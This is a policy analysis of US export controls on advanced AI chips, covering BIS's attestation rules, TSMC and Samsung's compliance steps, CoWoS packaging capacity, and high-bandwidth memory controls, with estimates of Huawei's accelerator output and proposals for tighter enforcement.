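According to ETNews, a designer loses both attestation routes if it is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. D:1 lists countries of national-security concern, including China and Russia. D:4 concerns missile technology and includes several Gulf states. A designer in any of these places can now overcome the presumption only by being approved or authorized.

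| Designer without BIS approval | Can it use its own datasheet? | Can a foundry or approved packager clear a small chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese start-up with Taiwanese owners | Yes, while authorized | Yes |
| Singaporean start-up with Singaporean owners | No | Not since November 2026 |
| Taiwanese subsidiary of a Chinese company | No | Not since November 2026 |
| Chinese phone maker | No | Not since November 2026 |

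The Singaporean start-up can still apply for approval because Singapore isn't in D:5, but the Chinese phone maker can't. The start-up can't have authorized status while it waits for BIS to decide, because Singapore isn't in A:1 or A:5. Until then, it will generally need a licence to receive its chips, however small they are.

Israel's status is unclear because it belongs to D:4 but also to A:6, another group of US partners. In earlier licence requirements for AI chips, BIS used the same D groups but exempted countries that were also in A:5 or A:6. Unless that exemption carries over to the attestation routes, Israel's many chip start-ups can no longer use the transistor count. BIS's wording favours the exemption, because the summary refers to places that face a licence requirement, not to the D groups as such.

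BIS also expects foundries to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in D:5 countries or Macau. This is wider than finding the ultimate parent, and foundries can get it wrong by simply multiplying shares. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 60% of a designer in Japan. The Chinese company's economic share of the designer is

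0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36%

The Chinese company can control the designer through what looks like a minority stake, because it has a majority of the votes at both levels. A foundry has to trace control up the ownership chain one company at a time.

The rule took effect three days after BIS released it. Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way. Wafers still inside a factory apparently don't qualify, even if the customer ordered them months earlier under the old rules.

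### What TSMC and Samsung did

TSMC's internal guidance reportedly bars it from making chips at 16 nm or below for affected Chinese customers without a licence, and generally limits those customers to 28 and 40 nm chips without HBM or advanced packaging. This comes from a Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times, that cited two people familiar with the guidance. TSMC said publicly only that it was aware of the regulations and would comply with them.

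The limits on older chips go further than the presumption requires, since the presumption doesn't cover an ordinary 28 nm processor. TSMC may have decided that a Chinese customer asking for HBM or advanced packaging with a 28 nm processor was probably building an accelerator, and that after Sophgo the order wasn't worth the risk.

In its guidance, TSMC also asks staff to look more closely at where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, who packages their chips and how the chips travel. The checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. They are probably the most useful part of TSMC's response, because a company trying to hide its Chinese ownership would avoid using an address in China. The guidance doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the checks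 are.

Some customers with no obvious link to China have been affected too. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese chip developers while it reviewed their compliance.

Samsung told Chinese customers that some shipments would stop until they had US licences. The Financial Times named two of Samsung's customers, Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026). Samsung still supplies some chips to those companies, and nobody has confirmed how many shipments it halted.

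Baidu and ByteDance both develop their own AI chips. According to the same account, some Chinese firms had obtained chips without a licence by getting an independent packaging or testing company to confirm that the chips were outside the controls. If the two companies' paused orders included accelerators cleared in this way, AI chips were getting through the transistor test. The reports don't establish that, and Reuters couldn't verify how Chinese designers had kept their access to TSMC's 7 nm process.

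### Judging the company or judging the chip

BIS now applies a headquarters test to designers in the affected countries and a chip test to most others. The headquarters test is clearly better against a Chinese company that is open about its ownership. Previously, such a company could have kept an accelerator under the transistor limit, where Google's fourth-generation TPU would fall, or split a large one into several small packages. Changing the design no longer helps, because the foundry has to presume that every advanced chip from that company is an accelerator. The foundry can also check where a company has its headquarters without analysing a confidential layout.

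The burden falls mainly on harmless chips. In October 2026 TSMC could have cleared Xiaomi's phone processor, the XRING O1, without a licence, but now it can't. Morales reports that chips for televisions and cars are also at risk, because many of them use 16 and 14 nm processes that are about a decade old.

BIS can license such chips. According to 박, an industry source quoted by the Financial Times thought officials would probably approve consumer phone chips but warned that the delay could seriously disrupt production. Phone makers replace their top processor about once a year, so a three-month wait for a licence could use up a quarter of its time on the market. BIS is also poorly equipped to decide quickly, because its forecast of 375 extra licence applications a year assumed that the attestation routes were open to everyone, and its small staff will now have to review many chips that pose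 no risk.

Supporters of the rule could reply that its benefits justify this. The transistor limit worked only if nobody could build a good accelerator below it, and BIS can't foresee every design. With a licence application, officials see the chip and its customer before the foundry ships anything. They can approve a phone processor and refuse an accelerator with the same number of transistors, which a foundry relying on the count could not do.

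That is a good argument for licensing unusual chips, but a weaker one for licensing every television chip. BIS could let foundries and approved packagers clear Chinese designs that have no HBM and fall below a lower transistor limit, perhaps 25 billion. The XRING O1 would qualify, but the TPU would not because it has HBM. A determined buyer could still connect many small chips without HBM, but they would be a slow, expensive substitute for proper accelerators. The exemption would also let BIS staff focus on the applications that matter. Its conditions would have to apply to the whole package, because a customer could otherwise have a different packager add HBM to the dies.

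The headquarters test is weakest against hidden owners. A Chinese company could have a nominee (someone who holds shares for someone else) set up a designer in Taiwan or Japan, and the ownership records would show no Chinese parent. The company's founders could also move its headquarters there but keep their staff and customers in China. The House Select Committee on China has already found Chinese firms using shell companies to avoid foundries' checks.

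The November rule does little about this, the most dangerous kind of deception. It stops openly Chinese designers from using the transistor test, but a Chinese designer that hides its ownership well enough to gain authorized status can still skip the test with a false datasheet.

BIS could fix much of this by applying both tests to authorized designers. A foundry would accept such a designer's datasheet only if the finished package also passed the transistor count, and designers of larger chips would have to wait for BIS to approve them. Start-ups in allied countries would reasonably object, because some are designing large accelerators and can't wait that long. But the delay would be much easier to justify if BIS committed to a deadline for its decisions, which the current rule doesn't require.

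## Advanced packaging as an enforcement point

The company that packages a chip can see how many dies and memory stacks go into it, even if a front company gave the foundry a false datasheet. TSMC packages most AI accelerators, using its CoWoS process to join the compute dies to HBM. But a packager can only check the dies it receives, and Huawei seems to have had its TSMC-made dies packaged in China.

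### How CoWoS joins the parts

TSMC starts with the interposer, the layer that wires the compute dies to the memory. In CoWoS-S, the older version, the interposer is one piece of silicon with wiring and usually no transistors, although it could carry security circuits. TSMC makes several interposers side by side on a 300 mm wafer. In CoWoS-L, which Nvidia adopted for its Blackwell GPUs, small silicon bridges inside a moulded layer carry the densest connections. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company, forecast that CoWoS-L would rise to 75% of CoWoS by the end of 2026.

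Machines then place tested compute dies and HBM stacks on the interposer wafer, which is the "chip-on-wafer" part of the name. Heat joins thousands of tiny solder bumps under each part to matching pads on the wafer. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer to expose the vertical connections, and saws the wafer into modules.

In the "on-substrate" step, a machine mounts each module on a substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for a server board. The packager adds a lid and tests the result. According to Epoch AI, wafer testing and dicing take one to four weeks, and packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more.

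The company that does the chip-on-wafer step is the first outsider able to count both the compute dies and the memory stacks. The customer can't misstate the numbers without ordering a different product.

The packager still doesn't know what the chip will do after it ships. The designer can replace the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, so a chip held below a performance limit during the final test could run faster later. The packager knows where to send the order but often doesn't know who will use the chips, since the address may belong to a distributor or a server maker.

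TSMC sometimes does the chip-on-wafer step and leaves the substrate step to ASE of Taiwan or Amkor of the United States, the two largest outsourced packagers. TSMC then knows what is in each module, but the other company decides how many modules go on one substrate. An attestation about the finished package therefore has to come from the company that completes it.

### Capacity and customers

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so outsiders rely on analysts and supply-chain leaks. Epoch AI used a range of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. More recent estimates are higher. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, put TSMC's target at 125,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, gives 130,000 by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen (2026) reports market rumors of at least 200,000 for 2027 in *TSMC CoWoS output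 reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

Other packagers are growing too. Investors cited in TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) expected TSMC to reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026 and its outsourcing partners to add 50,000 to 60,000, which would give TSMC 67% to 74% of the total. In 2025, DIGITIMES forecast that 28% of 2026 capacity would be "CoWoS-like". If that means similar packaging from other companies, as it appears to, TSMC would have the other 72%.

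The advanced packaging market is less concentrated than Akimitsu's score of 8,100 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index suggests. A score that high implies a leading share of about 90%. If TSMC had 70% and two others split the rest equally, the score would be 70² + 15² + 15² = 5,350. The lower concentration matters little to a regulator so far, since the main newcomers are TSMC's own partners and are already on the US list of approved packagers. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC's packaging has no alternative of comparable scale or yield. That still seems true if each competitor is considered alone, but less so if they are taken together.

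Nvidia is by far the largest customer. Epoch AI estimates that it used 58.5% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a July 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need 595,000 wafers in 2026, with about 510,000 coming from TSMC and the rest, about a seventh, from other suppliers. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a later DIGITIMES estimate that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's output, with Broadcom and AMD the next-largest customers.

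The higher booking is plausible. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily from about 70,000 wafers a month to 130,000 during 2026, it would process about 1.2 million wafers that year, and Nvidia would have roughly two-thirds of them. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share to rise and Nvidia's to fall in 2027.

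Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that supply was still short in September. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cited a report, unconfirmed by TSMC, that prices might rise by 20%. A shortage helps enforcement a little, because an unknown company will struggle to get a place in the queue and TSMC can more easily turn it away.

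### From wafers to accelerators

The number of accelerators a packaging line can make depends on how many interposers fit on a wafer and how many packages pass the final test:

accelerators = wafers × packages per wafer × yield

An accelerator might have eight HBM stacks and two compute dies, each 26 by 33 mm, about the largest that standard lithography can print. Epoch's method allows 11 by 11 mm for each stack. The two dies form a block of 52 by 33 mm, and four stacks fit along each long side, so the interposer measures about 52 by 55 mm. If TSMC cuts on a straight grid and can't use the outer 3 mm of the wafer, 16 interposers fit on each wafer.

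TSMC's yield is above 98%, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. Epoch assumed 95–99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat less for CoWoS-L. At 98%, a month's output would be

130,000 × 16 × 0.98 ≈ 2.04 million

A smaller accelerator with one such die and six stacks needs an interposer of about 48 by 33 mm, and around 30 of those fit on a wafer.

| Wafers in one month | Two-die accelerators | One-die accelerators |
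|---|---|---|
| 130,000 (all capacity) | 2.04 million | 3.8 million |
| 78,000 (a 60% share, like Nvidia's) | 1.22 million | 2.3 million |
| 1,300 (1% of capacity) | 20,000 | 38,000 |

The first row is an upper limit, because TSMC reaches that rate only at the end of the year and also uses CoWoS for other kinds of chip. The last row matters more for enforcement, because one per cent of a month's wafers would supply a large data centre. Public estimates of TSMC's capacity differ by tens of per cent, so comparing published capacity with published sales could not reveal a diversion of that size. An inspector would need the packager's own record of every package.

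Wafers will also become a worse unit of measurement. TSMC plans to move some packaging from round wafers to rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges. TrendForce reports that pilot production should start in mid-2027 and full production in 2028 or 2029. A reporting duty that counts packages would still work after that change.

### The approved packagers

BIS created its list of approved packagers so that foundries could rely on the packager, rather than the customer, for information about the finished package. The packager attests to the package's transistor count and, for the higher transistor limits that start in 2027, to the absence of HBM.

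The list still had 24 names in November 2026, according to ETNews. The Bureau of Industry and Security compiled the first list without applications from the companies. It looked for packagers that already handled advanced logic chips and had headquarters outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, then worked with other US agencies to vet each one using public and government information.

Only a handful of the 24 listed companies, including TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Samsung and Intel, can join large compute dies to HBM in the quantities needed to build AI accelerators. The others are useful for clearing ordinary chips, which is the attestation's main purpose. Among them, Ardentec and Doosan Tesna mainly test chips, and Steco mostly packages chips that drive displays.

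A company that wants to join the list has to disclose its owners, keep records and agree to US conditions. BIS's January 2025 rule gives two descriptions of who may apply. One covers companies with credible plans to assemble, test or package chips of any kind. The other covers packagers that plan to handle controlled accelerators from an approved designer. Under the second, a packager that only wanted to clear small chips for start-ups couldn't apply, which would defeat much of the list's purpose.

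Approved packagers have few reporting duties. They must promptly tell BIS about important changes to the information they supplied, such as a new owner. They don't have to file regular reports on what they package, although they are the companies best placed to count new accelerators. BIS has said that it may impose reporting on an approved packager that raises security concerns.

### What Korean packagers stand to lose

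Six of the 24 are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. ETNews reported fears that the November 2026 rule would hurt these companies and Samsung's foundry, because it closed the attestation route to designers based in China, much of Southeast Asia and other listed places, or with owners there. The route's main users had been small and medium-sized designers without approved status.

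A Korean packager can still package the chip, but using one no longer removes the need for a licence. In October, a Singaporean start-up had good reason to choose an approved packager, which could save it a licence application. Now it needs a licence whichever packager it uses, unless BIS approves the start-up itself. The change came so quickly that some packagers were probably holding dies for customers who could no longer collect them.

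BIS says the change gives the government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. This addresses the security concern but not the commercial harm to the Korean companies, which had passed US vetting but lost business over doubts about their customers. No public estimate of the lost orders seems to exist.

The damage may be smaller than they fear. After the 31 December deadline, a Taiwanese, Japanese or European designer that hasn't applied for approval won't be able to rely on its own datasheet. If its chip is small enough, it will need either a foundry that also packages the chip or an approved packager. Korean companies could win some of that work, although these designers may order less than the customers the companies have lost. Morrison Foerster suggests that packagers consider raising their concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations.

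### Taking the dies elsewhere

Advanced packaging is easier to copy than the process of making a leading-edge die. A plain silicon interposer contains only wiring, so an older factory can make one. Chen reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, whereas a leading-edge foundry takes years to build. TSMC expects its CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold in total, which is faster than anyone could expand leading-edge wafer production.

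The clearest evidence is the Ascend 910B, which had a TSMC die in what looked like a Chinese copy of CoWoS-S. heise online mentions JCET, China's largest packaging company, as a specialist in the field, but nobody has publicly shown that it assembled the 910B. Tongfu, another large Chinese packager, has years of experience with advanced processors because it packages many of AMD's.

Chinese packaging appears to be less reliable. At the 75% yield reported for the 910C, 2 million good dies, used two per accelerator, would make 750,000 accelerators, compared with 980,000 at TSMC's 98%. Losing access to TSMC's packaging would therefore reduce Huawei's output by about 23% and waste a lot of scarce memory. That is a serious loss, but it wouldn't stop a company that already had the dies from making accelerators.

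JCET and Tongfu also have plants outside China, including JCET's in South Korea and Tongfu's in Malaysia. BIS can't approve these plants because their ultimate parents are Chinese, but AMD can still use them for ordinary processors by relying on its own datasheets.

The alternatives outside China are less worrying. Intel's EMIB places small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a full interposer. According to AsiaAI.FYI, Intel is offering a newer version, EMIB-T, for custom AI chips from customers such as Google and Amazon. When asked about EMIB in July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that CoWoS capacity remained very tight (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Samsung's I-Cube is similar to CoWoS, and Samsung also makes logic dies and HBM. If a customer buys all three from Samsung, one company can see the whole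 chip from wafer to final test.

More packagers mean more shipments of bare dies. A die might go from TSMC to Intel, or from TSMC's plant in Arizona to a packager in Taiwan. These shipments are legitimate, but dies could go missing from any of them, and the foundry and packager would have to compare their counts to notice.

### Packaging the dies before release

A government could require foundries to withhold dies from the designer until an approved site has packaged them. Under this rule, Sophgo would have had to ask TSMC or an approved packager to add memory to its dies, which would have made it obvious that the dies were for an accelerator. It could have asked for a package without memory, but a packaged die is very hard to move to another package that has memory.

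Current US rules come close to this for unvetted designers that rely on the transistor count. An authorized designer can still take bare dies away if its datasheet puts the chip outside the controls. Under the original terms of License Exception ACM, dies for acknowledged accelerators can also go to packagers that BIS has never reviewed. BIS could close both gaps by requiring an approved packager.

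This would take up little extra capacity for genuine accelerators, since they need advanced packaging anyway and most already get it from TSMC or its partners. Epoch prices a CoWoS-L wafer at about $17,000, or roughly $1,100 for each of the large accelerators in the example. The burden would fall on authorized designers of phone, car and network chips, who might have to leave a cheaper packager. Ordinary packaging isn't in short supply, though, and BIS could exempt companies it has fully approved.

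The requirement would work only if someone checked that the dies going in matched the packages coming out:

good dies received = dies in shipped packages + dies in failed packages + dies in stock

Suppose a customer orders 100,000 two-die accelerators. At a 98% yield, the packager needs about 204,000 dies. If it falsely reported a 90% yield, it could claim to need about 222,000. It could then ship out the extra 18,000 dies as supposed scrap, and a Chinese packager with a 75% yield could turn them into about 6,800 accelerators. Inspectors could prevent this by having the packager keep its failed packages to be counted, because it would have no packages to show for the failures it invented.

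Packaging before release would also give officials more time, but not enough under the current quarterly reporting schedule. Epoch assumes that the accelerator ships about ten weeks after the foundry completes the wafer, but a quarterly report can take 17 weeks to reach BIS. A monthly report, due two weeks after the end of each month, would arrive within about six and a half weeks, while the dies were still at the packager.

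None of this would stop a buyer from smuggling finished accelerators, as the server cases in Taiwan show. But finished accelerators are easier to trace than bare dies, because the packager can record each one's serial number and the foundry no longer has to guess what its customer is building.

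## High-bandwidth memory as an enforcement point

Huawei needed high-bandwidth memory to turn its TSMC-made dies into accelerators. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run short of this memory before dies. Three companies make nearly all of it, and since 31 December 2024 they have needed a US licence to send it to China.

### Why accelerators need HBM

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes (GB). Eight stacks of HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, together deliver about 3,280 GB per second, enough to read the whole model 47 times a second. Twelve chips of GDDR6, the memory on many gaming cards, deliver 768 GB per second, enough to read it 11 times.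 Operators can serve many users with each read, but memory still limits how fast a chip can generate text.

The difference comes mainly from the number of data lines, which is 1,024 for an HBM2E stack and 32 for a GDDR6 chip. Matching the eight stacks would take about 51 GDDR6 chips, which would cover almost ten times the area and wouldn't fit close enough to the processor. This explains the Bureau of Industry and Security's finding that almost all advanced chips meant for AI data centres contain HBM.

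### How memory makers build a stack

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. The manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes into each wafer and fills them with metal to make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between dies. US controls cover etching tools that can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. The manufacturer then grinds the wafer down from the back and etches away a little more silicon to reveal the ends of the vias.

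Machines stack the thinned dies, typically 8 or 12, and bond them with heat and pressure. The stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the memory and the processor and could also hold governance features.

One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of n layers succeeds with probability p, and faults are independent, the share of working stacks is

yield = pⁿ

A newcomer can be fairly good at every step and still throw away most of its stacks. In a 12-layer stack, a 97% success rate per layer gives a yield of 69%, but 89% gives only 25%. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments to* (2026) reports similar yields, roughly 70% for SK Hynix and 20–30% for the Chinese memory maker CXMT.

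Established companies have trouble too. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that problems with data signals delayed customers' approval of HBM4, SK Hynix's newest generation. The company reportedly moved some production capacity to ordinary DRAM in the meantime.

### The three suppliers

EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives estimates of each company's share of HBM revenue. The second-quarter figures total 101%, presumably because of rounding.

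| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% |

Samsung may have since taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein, cited by 권, estimated Samsung's third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein based these estimates on South Korean export statistics, using the regions where each company produces or packages its memory, so they are less certain than company accounts.

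It matters little to a regulator which of the two is ahead. Market concentration on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from about 4,250 in the first quarter to about 3,900 in the second, but the same three firms still share the market.

### The December 2024 control

The Bureau of Industry and Security created category 3A090.c for HBM in a rule announced on 2 December 2024. Memory falls into it if its "memory bandwidth density" is above 2 GB per second per square millimetre:

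memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

In a typical HBM2E stack, each of the 1,024 data lines carries 3.2 gigabits per second. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes:

1,024 × 3.2 ÷ 8 = 409.6 GB/s

The stack measures about 10 by 11 mm, so its density is 409.6 ÷ 110, or about 3.7. The other rows in the table also use typical figures.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Area | Density | In 3A090.c? |
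|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 chip | 64 GB/s | 168 mm² | 0.4 | No |
| HBM2 stack | 256 GB/s | 92 mm² | 2.8 | Yes |
| HBM2E stack | 410 GB/s | 110 mm² | 3.7 | Yes |
| HBM3 stack | 819 GB/s | 121 mm² | 6.8 | Yes |

The control's formula covers HBM2E, although Patel and colleagues describe the control as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E. BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

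A limit on bandwidth alone would have been easier to avoid, because a designer could have used more stacks, each smaller and slower. The threshold also leaves a wide gap between HBM and ordinary memory, so suppliers of gaming cards and laptops don't need to worry about it.

The licence requirement covers HBM shipped to China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries. It also covers HBM shipped elsewhere to companies headquartered in those places, if the supplier knows they are headquartered there. Officials presume approval when the recipient in China belongs to a company from elsewhere, and refusal when it is Chinese.

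HBM no longer falls within the category once it is packaged with a processor, provided that processing is the combined chip's main function. If the chip is powerful enough, the controls on accelerators apply instead. The base die in an HBM stack doesn't count as a processor for this purpose, because otherwise every stack would fall outside the category.

This treatment is sensible for genuine products, but someone could easily abuse it by attaching controlled memory to a processor that nobody wants. BIS could argue that a package with a useless processor has no real processing function and is still HBM, but an explicit rule would be safer.

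### The licence exception and its stack count

License Exception HBM lets exporters ship some older memory to packaging sites in China without a licence. The memory's density must be below 3.3, which rules out HBM2E and leaves only slower HBM2 among the stacks in the table. The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or a close partner country, and can't have an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country.

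The designer of the finished chip has to buy the high-bandwidth memory directly, and the exporter has to ship it straight to the packaging site. Distributors can't take part. The packaging site can't be a plant in China that makes advanced chips.

A packaging site owned by an American or allied company must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the named designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it shipped. If the numbers differ by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping anything more to that designer or site. If it can't, it must report the problem to BIS within 60 days.

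Chips packaged under the exception generally can't themselves be controlled accelerators. A temporary general licence allows some controlled accelerators if they are for approved uses outside China and other restricted destinations. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* gives the licence's expiry date as 31 December 2026.

The exception covers so little modern memory that its direct effect must be small. BIS expected only ten extra notifications a year. The exception is useful as a working model of how a supplier could count stacks as they leave and as they come back. A US government notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), introduced a code for these shipments in export filings. But US filings record goods leaving the United States, so the code won't help officials count stacks sent from South Korea.

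### Changes in 2025 and 2026

China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls during trade talks in 2025. Patel and colleagues thought it significant that Beijing did not also ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. The request is some evidence that memory was the scarcest part, although what negotiators ask for also depends on what they think they can get.

No public concession on HBM seems to have followed. The main export-control concession in the November 2025 truce was the Bureau of Industry and Security's suspension of the affiliates rule. After a November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

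China can still get some HBM inside finished accelerators, whose export officials can approve case by case under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). If they licensed 100,000 accelerators with six stacks each, 600,000 stacks would enter the country legally. The stacks are hard to remove undamaged, so they would add to China's computing power but do little to help its chipmakers.

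The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not tighten its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) much in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the new restriction on data centres that serve Chinese companies excludes HBM. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries probably excludes it too, because BIS added those countries to a paragraph of the regulations, and it had left HBM out of that paragraph in 2024.

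This matters most for Malaysia, which received 22% of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026, according to 권. Malaysia has a large packaging industry, so the figure does not indicate wrongdoing. BIS considers the country risky enough to require licences for finished accelerators, but apparently does not require them for the memory needed to build those accelerators.

### The stock that reached China

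Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM for Western accelerators, and its Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. Sales to companies that weren't on the Entity List were generally legal until the control took effect.

Suppliers had 29 days between the announcement and the compliance date. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 7 million stacks in that gap, more than half of China's total. They write that Samsung exported as much as it could throughout the quarter, so some of the 7 million may have left before the announcement. Either way, the delay weakened the rule, and it was far longer than the three days BIS allowed in November 2026.

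Physical evidence supports the general picture. TechInsights found older HBM in Ascend 910Cs that also contained parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law. We would expect a stockpile to contain older memory, but this doesn't prove that the stacks left South Korea before the deadline, because manufacturers often keep making an older generation after introducing a new one.

Patel and colleagues report that some HBM reached China after the deadline in packages whose processors didn't work. Revenue at the companies involved returned to normal after they exposed this trade, so they believe it stopped, though they don't rule out other routes. They haven't said publicly how many stacks were diverted, so it is hard to judge whether smuggling was significant compared with the legal stockpile.

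### From stacks to accelerators

A stock of memory limits how many accelerators its owner can make, as does a stock of compute dies. The lower limit applies:

accelerators ≤ y × min(D ÷ d, S ÷ n)

D is the number of working dies, and d is the number each accelerator needs. S and n are the corresponding numbers for memory stacks, and y is the share of accelerators that survive packaging. A 910C uses two dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which implies eight stacks each.

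| Stacks | 910Cs with no losses | 910Cs if 75% survive packaging |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million (all sources) | 1,625,000 | about 1,220,000 |
| 11.4 million (direct from Samsung) | 1,425,000 | about 1,070,000 |
| 7 million (Samsung's reported last-minute sales) | 875,000 | about 656,000 |

The figures would be right only if every stack worked and Huawei used all of them in 910Cs. Other Chinese designers also need HBM, so Huawei's actual maximum was lower.

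Huawei reportedly got 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses, so its supplies of dies and memory roughly matched. SMIC then began supplying more dies, but nobody could legally replace the foreign memory. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made 1,175,000 accelerators in 2025 instead of 805,000. For 2026 they forecast about 300,000 with the controls and no smuggling, and more than 5 million without a memory shortage. The higher forecast overstates what the controls prevented, because it assumes that China's leading-edge factories would make almost nothing but Ascend dies.

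Their shipment estimates also allow a rough check on the 13 million stacks. If a 910B, which has one compute die, uses four stacks, and every Ascend shipped in 2024 was a 910B, Huawei would have used about 2 million stacks that year. Allowing for a 25% packaging loss on the 910Cs, the 2025 shipments would have needed another 7.6 million, for a total of about 9.6 million.

That leaves 3.4 million stacks, enough for another 425,000 910Cs before packaging losses. Yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Other designers could have used the remaining stacks, or the estimate of 13 million could be too high. Determining which is right would require the suppliers' sales records and the packagers' counts.

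### What a memory maker can check

HBM suppliers deal directly with a small number of large buyers. SK Hynix had long-term agreements with 14 major customers in October 2026, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026). It can investigate so few customers far more thoroughly than a foundry can investigate every designer of phone, car and network chips.

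However, a supplier may not know which processor its memory will serve. HBM follows industry standards, so a stack sold for a network chip can end up beside an accelerator's compute die. Large customers work closely with memory makers on the newest generations, so the makers learn a lot about the customers' products. Buyers of older generations can disclose less because they need less help.

A supplier can still identify a suspicious buyer by the size of its orders. Before selling millions of stacks to Chinese customers, Samsung could have asked which of their products needed so much memory and whether those products were on sale. But unlike TSMC's sales to Sophgo, Samsung's were mostly legal at the time, so it had little reason to ask.

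Suppliers now have less to gain from accepting a questionable order. SK Hynix's revenue passed $75 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and HBM brought in only about a tenth of that by Bernstein's estimate. Ordinary DRAM has become very profitable, and a supplier that turns away an HBM customer can use much of the same capacity to make it. Samsung was in the opposite position in 2024, when it had plenty of HBM and few Western buyers. Suppliers could face that situation again if the memory shortage ends, so rules shouldn't depend on it lasting.

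### Selling only to approved packaging sites

A stronger rule would require memory makers to ship HBM only to packaging sites that BIS has approved. Few approved packagers can join HBM to large compute dies, so suppliers would have few addresses to check. Front companies and distributors could still place orders, but they could not receive loose stacks.

Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS could require a licence for HBM shipped anywhere and exempt shipments to approved sites. Most legitimate buyers would notice little change, since their memory already goes to TSMC or another large packager. The main losers would be packagers that BIS hasn't reviewed, including some in Malaysia, so BIS would have to approve suitable ones before the rule took effect.

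South Korea's cooperation would be essential, as Patel and colleagues argue, because two of the three suppliers are Korean.

### Matching stacks with accelerators

An approved site could still divert memory. To detect this, an inspector could compare the memory maker's deliveries with the packager's output and stock, as with the dies. The comparison also helps catch missing compute dies. In the earlier example, a packager makes 100,000 accelerators, each with two dies and eight stacks, at a 98% yield, so it needs about 816,000 stacks. If it falsely claims a 90% yield to hide 18,000 stolen dies, that claim implies it used about 889,000 stacks. The memory maker's records would show that the packager never received the other 73,000.

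A more careful thief would also order the extra memory. The records would then match, and the thief would have enough dies and memory stacks for about 9,000 more accelerators. Only a count of the failed packages would expose the fraud.

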